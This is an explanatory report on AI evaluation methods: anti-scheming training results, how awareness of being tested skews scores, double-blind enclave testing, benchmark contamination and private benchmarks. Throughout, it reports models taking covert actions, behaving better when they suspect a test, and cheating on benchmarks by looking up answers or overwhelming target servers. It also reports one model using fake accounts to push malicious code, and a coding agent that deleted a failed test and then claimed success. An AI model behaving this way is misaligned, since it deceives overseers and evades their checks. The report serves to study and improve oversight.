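To test whether the training generalised, the researchers assembled 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, all far from the training data and different from it in more than wording. The average rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% of runs to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

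At a rate of 0.4%, a model would still take about four covert actions in 1,000 situations like these. The researchers also applied the method to a model they had first trained to pursue a hidden goal. The method largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, but further adversarial testing still found misbehaviour. The study did not cover the hardest case, a model that already schemes and tries to deceive its developers during the training.

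### How much of the improvement recognition could explain

The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that the rate for o3 rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the team removed every training example that mentioned being tested, but the awareness still rose during a very small training run. Hobbhahn expects the same to happen at any developer that trains models with reinforcement learning.

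To measure how recognising a test affects behaviour, Schoen and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with versions that did or did not treat the situation as a test, then let the model continue. Everything else stayed the same, so any change in behaviour had to come from the edited reasoning. Awareness of a test reduced covert actions. Each one-percentage-point drop in the share of runs with awareness typically raised the rate of covert actions by 0.03 to 0.31 percentage points.

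These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much awareness contributed. Even at the top of the range, a 2.2-point rise in o3's stated awareness would account for about 0.7 points of the observed 12.6-point fall. To explain the whole fall, awareness would have had to rise by about 41 points, with nearly all of that rise unstated.

This calculation does not cover the possibility that the original o3 already recognised most of the tests without saying so, and that the training taught it to behave well only in those cases. Covert actions on the tests would then fall sharply even though recognition hardly rose. If the trained model behaved perfectly when it recognised a test and took covert actions 13% of the time otherwise, each percentage point of awareness removed would raise the covert action rate by 0.13 percentage points, which is within the measured range. This comparison is approximate,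 because the environments in this experiment may not have had average rates of covert action, but it shows why the researchers could not rule out that recognition produced part of the improvement.

Since 2025, it has become more plausible that a model could recognise a test without saying so. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best model could only manage problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent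 models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model that can do hard mathematics without written steps can presumably also notice a test without writing that down.

### Why the holdout gap stays near zero

Let r be the share of cases in which a model recognises a test, f₁ its failure rate in those cases, and f₀ its failure rate in the others. Its overall failure rate is

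r f₁ + (1 − r) f₀

If the development suite S and the holdout H are otherwise equally difficult, so that f₁ and f₀ are the same for both, the holdout gap is

(r_S − r_H)(f₀ − f₁)

Similarly, the difference between the holdout score and the score in use, U, is

(r_H − r_U)(f₀ − f₁)

When the model recognises both suites as tests equally often, the gap is zero, no matter how much better the model behaves when it recognises a test. In the table's invented example, the model recognises 90% of cases in each suite as tests and mistakes 10% of situations in real use for tests.

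| Failure rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| When the model recognises a test | 10% | 1% |
| When it does not | 16% | 15% |
| Development suite | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Frozen holdout | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Real use | 15.4% | 13.6% |

After training, the model scores 97.6% on both suites and 86.4% in use, so the holdout gap is zero while the difference that matters to users is 11.2 points. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one can reveal ordinary overfitting, but it doesn't help here. Training reduced failures by 8.2 points on both suites, so all of the improvement seems to carry over, yet failures in use fell by only 1.8 points.

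The second formula depends on how much more often a model suspects a test during testing than in ordinary use, not on how often it suspects one overall. The researcher Igor Ivanov makes this point about models that expect evaluations all the time. If a model suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, its behaviour in tests is still informative. In the example, a model that suspected a test in 90% of real situations would also fail 2.4% of the time in real use.

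### The figures of 43% and 96%

Anthropic reports that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema explains, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. Only scores of 6 or more count towards the 43%. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence of awareness is weak, or that the model is aware but its awareness is unconnected to anything it does.

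AISI's figure is more than twice as high. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, a version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技.

The two figures are compatible because they count different things. A run in which the model briefly wonders whether it is being tested, decides that it doesn't matter and carries on would count towards the 96% but not the 43%. The tests also differed, and the model versions may have too. The figures therefore don't mean that Mythos 5.2 was unaware of being tested in the other 57% of Anthropic's transcripts, or that awareness shaped its behaviour in 96% of AISI's runs.

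Neither figure can be used as r in the formulas above, because considering a possibility is not the same as believing it, and Anthropic's threshold excludes awareness that has no effect. The figures also don't give the difference between f₀ and f₁. In the 43%, awareness might have led only to harmless choices, such as asking the user an extra question, or it might have prevented a failure every time. Taken at face value, the figure is consistent with a change in the failure rate of up to 43 points in either direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a related limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

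Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested. Longterm Wiki identifies the evaluator as Apollo and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's Muse Spark later produced such mentions more often than any other model Apollo had seen. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Muse Spark's reasoning mentioned Apollo by name and included the phrase "classic alignment honeypots" about some scenarios.

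### When recognition makes behaviour worse

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to pressure a developer to approve malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications.

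If a model takes more risks because it thinks the people in a scenario aren't real, f₁ is higher than f₀, and tests make the model look worse than it is in use. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In those cases the belief in a simulation looks more like an excuse than a cause, and the model might well do the same outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

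Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The two possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being evaluated, which the anti-scheming study could not fully separate.

### Suites that differ in realism

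A team can reveal the effect of recognition by building a holdout that the model recognises as a test less often. If the model in the example recognised only 30% of the holdout cases, it would fail 10.8% of them after training, and the gap would be 8.4 points. The model would have memorised nothing, but many readers would take the gap as a sign that it had memorised the development cases.

The two suites also allow a rough estimate of the failure rate in real use. Recognition is 60 points lower on the realistic holdout and failures are 8.4 points higher, so each one-point drop in recognition adds 0.14 points to the failure rate. Recognition is another 20 points lower in real use, which adds 2.8 points and gives the correct failure rate of 13.6%. Some errors in measuring recognition don't affect the estimate. If, in every setting, the model mentions only half of the tests it recognises, the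 measured differences in recognition halve and the effect per point doubles, which cancels out. The estimate will be wrong if the model mentions a larger share of the tests it recognises in one setting than in another, or if the realistic cases are also harder.

Realistic tests are hard to build. Longterm Wiki reports that models gave some of Ivanov's earlier scheming scenarios a 90% to 98% probability of being evaluations, and that rewriting the scenarios lowered this only to 80% to 90%. In the example, reducing recognition from 90% to 80% would raise the measured failure rate from 2.4% to 3.8%, still far below the 13.6% in use. Ivanov says that a newer set of tests, LURE, is indistinguishable from records of real use.

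Some clues that a scenario is a test come from the task itself, so more realistic files and tools won't remove them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do. A model put in charge of such work could reasonably suspect a test. To separate clues in the task from clues in the setting, the institute compares its scenarios with records of tasks from actual deployment.

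### Evidence from real use

Records of real use avoid much of the problem because nobody staged the situations. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each occurred in about 2% of sessions. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the set. With this many sessions, the margin of error for each rate is about 0.3 percentage points either way.

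A developer could compare a rate of this kind with a holdout score for the same behaviour, if both use the same grader and similar tasks. The sessions in the study came from a public dataset and the traffic of Transluce, the organisation behind the study, so they may not represent other users. Ordinary sessions also contain few chances to do something catastrophic, which is why developers stage such situations. A team can combine real sessions with staged situations by taking a real session up to some point and adding a temptation there. The model may still recognise the added part as a test, so the team would have to check recognition again.

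### Reporting behaviour with and without recognition

A developer could also sort the runs on each suite by whether the model recognised a test and compare the failure rates. This comparison is easy to make but can mislead, because crude cases may be easier both to recognise and to handle. Suppose a suite has 100 crude cases, of which the model recognises 90, and 100 subtle cases, of which it recognises 10. Suppose also that the model fails 1% of the crude cases and 11% of the subtle ones, whether or not it recognises them. Across the whole suite, it then fails 2% of the cases it recognises and 10% of those it doesn't, and a reader would wrongly attribute the 8-point difference to recognition.

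Evaluators can avoid this error by changing whether the model recognises a case as a test while keeping the case itself the same. Schoen and colleagues did this by editing the model's reasoning, but editing the prompt is simpler. In a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable models, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) added a line to one honeypot saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

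| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the added line, the newer model improves on the older one by 23 points. With it, the improvement is 46 points, so a suite openly labelled as a test would double the apparent progress. The result covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. Still, it suggests that a developer can't measure the effect of recognition on one model and assume it will be the same for the next.

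The wording of such lines matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a particular marker when a situation looks like an evaluation. Telling the model it was not being evaluated brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. A developer who used only the deployment wording could therefore conclude that recognition hardly matters.

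Sorting runs by what the model writes may also miss much of the effect. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* compared about 32,000 responses from six models and found that test-like framing in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than test awareness stated in the reasoning. This correlation does not establish that the framing caused the changes. A developer could test for causation by randomly assigning the framing within each suite, and could publish the failure rate under each framing beside the holdout gap.

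## Double-blind testing: holdouts kept by an outside party

Most of the holdouts described so far stayed out of tuning only because the developer chose not to use them. An outside organisation can write and keep the test cases instead, but sending them to a model on the developer's servers gives the developer a copy. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested a Gemini model without showing Google the prompts or seeing the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

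### Why both sides have something to protect

A company can promise not to record an evaluator's prompts or train on them, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the pilot's technical report, warns that the prompts could still accidentally end up in a later training run. Evaluators also have reason to want more than a promise. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without adequate privacy for evaluators, it is difficult to fully trust their independence or their results.

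Alternatively, the evaluator can run the model. The US standards institute NIST is starting a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data in its own closed environment. Developers of the most advanced models rarely hand over their weights, which are very valuable and open to misuse. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the usual choice as risking either the prompts or the weights.

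The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its memory with keys that the computer's operator cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Two organisations that don't trust each other can check this fingerprint before sending anything to the machine.

### How the pilot worked

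Google held the weights and the code that runs the model. The prompts came from MLCommons, which runs AILuminate. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conducted the test. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange, and the enclave was a Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100 processor. The general procedure is as follows:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any grading code.
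2. One party starts the enclave. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special access.
3. Each party asks for the signed fingerprint and checks that the machine is running the expected software.
4. If their programs must fit together closely, the parties can exchange mock versions to build against.
5. Each party uploads its code and its confidential material. It may black out code that contains trade secrets, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
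6. Each party reviews the other's visible code and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party they agreed on.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed, and covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then graded. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

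Trask and colleagues report no safety scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini. It showed that two organisations were willing to trust an enclave with real secrets. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review rather than computing.

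### What the evaluator still had to trust

Trask and colleagues state three weaknesses. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite with open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or restrict it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm what is in it. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the report that contains the fingerprint.

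These weaknesses matter more because Google, the company under test in the pilot, was also the cloud provider. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together against them, so AVERI's protection from Google depended partly on Google itself. An accidental leak is still much less likely than when an evaluator sends prompts to a company's ordinary servers.

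The parties check the fingerprint before they upload anything, so it identifies the software but cannot show that the model weights are the ones customers use. An evaluator could test this by sending the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers.

### Four properties of a private holdout

Whether a test is private, independent, new, and different from what the developer practised on are separate questions, though people often assume that a private test has the other three properties. The pilot supplied some of these properties more fully than others.

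| Property | Meaning | AILuminate test | Singapore test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the items | The developer cannot see the cases | Yes, within the stated limits | Yes, within the stated limits |
| Independence of the authors | The developer had no part in writing the cases or the grading standard | Partly | Probably |
| Freshness | Nobody has used the cases to score this system or its earlier versions | Yes, on the first run | Unclear |
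| Difference in kind | The cases differ from the development suite in topic, style or setting | Little | Probably some |

Outside suppliers wrote the AILuminate prompts under confidentiality agreements, and AVERI graded the answers. However, an MLCommons working group defined the hazards and decided what counts as a violation. AIwire (2024) lists technical experts from Google among the group's members. Google therefore had some influence on the standard, even though it could not see the prompts.

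AILuminate's reserve prompts also belong to the same benchmark as its public practice prompts, so the two sets probably leave out the same things. The Singapore prompts probably differ more from what Google practised on, but outsiders don't know what Google's development suites contain.

A developer that tests many versions of a model on a secret suite and picks the best can get a score inflated by luck, even if nobody at the company has read a prompt. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the best. Double-blind tests therefore need a limit on the number of runs, or a rule that the evaluator publishes every result.

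Nor does an enclave hide the prompts from the model, which has to read them and may recognise a test.

The pilot's design could still produce an unusually informative holdout gap. An evaluator could run AILuminate's public practice prompts and its reserve prompts in the same enclave, mix the answers, and have the same people grade them. If prompts were assigned to the two sets at random, the gap would reflect only sampling error and fitting to the public prompts.

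### SWE-bench Verified: leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, shows what secrecy can prevent. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the repair, then writes its own repair. It passes if the repaired code passes tests that the model does not see. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers assigned to each.

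OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were responsible. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

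At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49, the tests rejected correct repairs because they required a particular detail, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had various faults.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, which is likely about the highest score that skill alone could earn. The best models were already close to that score, and further gains would come mainly from information about what the hidden tests required. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning included a mention that a later version of the software had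 added a setting with that name.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5 had the answers and tried different ways to get the models to produce them. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem description. OpenAI gives examples but no overall rate, so the analysis shows that contamination existed but not how many points it added.

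Keeping the 500 problems secret would have solved only part of this. The problems and their fixes came from public code that many developers use for training, so a model could have learned the answers without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI therefore recommends tasks that people write privately from scratch. In the meantime, it switched to the public part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer and milder cases of contamination under the same method.

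### Models that look up the answers

A model can also find the answers during the test, even if the benchmark appeared after the model's training ended. Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, for solutions that models had obtained by cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models found published answers online in 0.3% of records. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up later versions of the code in 0.1% of records. Both figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases.

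Averages across models can hide differences between them. CAISI reported that o3 was the only one of five models to succeed by looking up later code, which it did on 2 of 498 problems. That would add 0.4 percentage points to o3's score and nothing to the other models' scores.

The effect can be much larger in other tests. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* describes a Scale AI test in which blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, reduced performance by about 15%. Newer models still look for shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of hacking tests tried to get around the rules.

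A model may still be able to look up the answers to secret test items if those answers are available elsewhere. An enclave that blocks outgoing messages also stops the model from searching the web, but many tests of AI agents need an internet connection.

### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks to find out what makes a benchmark saturate, or stop distinguishing between the best models. They expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones, but found no meaningful difference.

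For each benchmark, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, and estimated the uncertainty in the difference. With n test cases, their formulas are

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

saturation index = exp( −[(s₁ − s₅)/SE]² )

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly tied and close to 0 when they are clearly apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. In a statistical model that considered many properties together, age and the number of test cases had the most consistent relationship with saturation. Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated and older ones more saturated, though the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks assembled by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age.

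The number of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate. Suppose a benchmark has 400 cases, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%. The saturation index is 0.86 (high) with √n and 0.05 (low) with n. When the researchers switched all 60 benchmarks to the usual standard error, only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

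A more basic problem with the comparison between public and private benchmarks is that only four of the 60 were private. Even if all 29 saturated benchmarks had been public, a standard exact test would give a p-value of about 0.11. Comparing the index itself is somewhat more sensitive, but four benchmarks are still too few to show that secrecy makes no difference, so Akhtar and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their results reject the idea that it does.

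Saturation also doesn't necessarily mean that scores are inflated. Models may be tied near the top because they have all learned the skill, in which case a private benchmark would saturate too, with accurate scores. The study therefore gives a reason not to expect a secret benchmark to stay useful indefinitely, but it does not weaken OpenAI's case for keeping answers away from models.

### Learning what a test is like without seeing it

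A developer can also adapt to a secret test by learning what kinds of task it contains. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants the highest score and may know some of the tasks that the evaluator doesn't.

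If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random and hides it until the model is finished, the developer does best by preparing for every task that might come up. This encourages work even on tasks the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer believes they might appear.

This advantage fades as the developer sees which tasks come up. Suppose there are N tasks in total and the evaluator uses k of them in each round. If the developer's first guess about the test matches what society needs, the harm from specialising after t rounds is at most a fixed maximum multiplied by

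kt / (kt + N)

With 400 tasks and ten per round, this fraction is 2% after one round, 20% after ten and 50% after forty. Using fewer tasks per round slows the developer's learning but makes each score noisier.

The evaluator has to add kinds of tasks that were missing, for example by studying failures that users report. New tasks of the existing kinds do not solve the problem, because the developer is learning those kinds. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on real test results, where the evaluator initially knew only 90 tasks covering four of eight skills. The harm from specialising rose at first and then fell when the evaluator made such corrections, but kept growing without them.

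The simulation assumes a perfectly strategic developer and an evaluator who can correct the test every round. Real evaluators update their tests more slowly. HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

A double-blind test slows the developer's learning because the tasks stay hidden after each round. The developer can still specialise when the evaluator publishes practice material of the same kind, as MLCommons does for AILuminate, and the holdout gap would not reveal that specialisation.

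### The costs of outside custody

Secrecy makes faulty items harder to find. Users of SWE-bench Verified, which is public, discovered that agents could read later fixes in the repository history, and OpenAI's engineers found faulty tests in the benchmark. On a secret benchmark, only the custodian and the people it chooses can check for such flaws.

Private benchmarks need the same checking. CAISI's version of the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench includes some private tasks. In at least 4.8% of records, a model passed by overwhelming the target server with traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Models did this far more often than they looked up answers on the two public benchmarks. The developers of the public version had found similar loopholes and published corrections, which CAISI planned to adopt.

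Labelling errors matter most for the safest systems. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5 of 1,000 secret prompts, and a mistake in the grading standard causes 10 of its safe answers to be marked as failures. The evaluator would report a failure rate of 1.5%, three times the true rate. A developer that cannot see the prompts could not show that two-thirds of the reported failures are labelling errors.

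Other researchers cannot repeat the test or analyse its errors, so they have to trust the custodian. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn that some custodians have business relationships with the companies they evaluate. A firm that sells training data and also runs a private benchmark may unintentionally favour its customers' models, because those models have learned the preferences of the people who grade them.

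In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions and answers private while publishing what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The organisers of the SAT, a US college admissions test, for example, keep the current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

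This openness helps readers judge the test as a whole, but someone still has to check the individual items. A custodian could give a second evaluator access to the prompts, answers and grades, and let the developer challenge a random sample of failures after the score is final. The custodian would then have to retire any prompts the developer had seen. NIST suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request, to keep them out of training data, and that evaluators share records of their tests.
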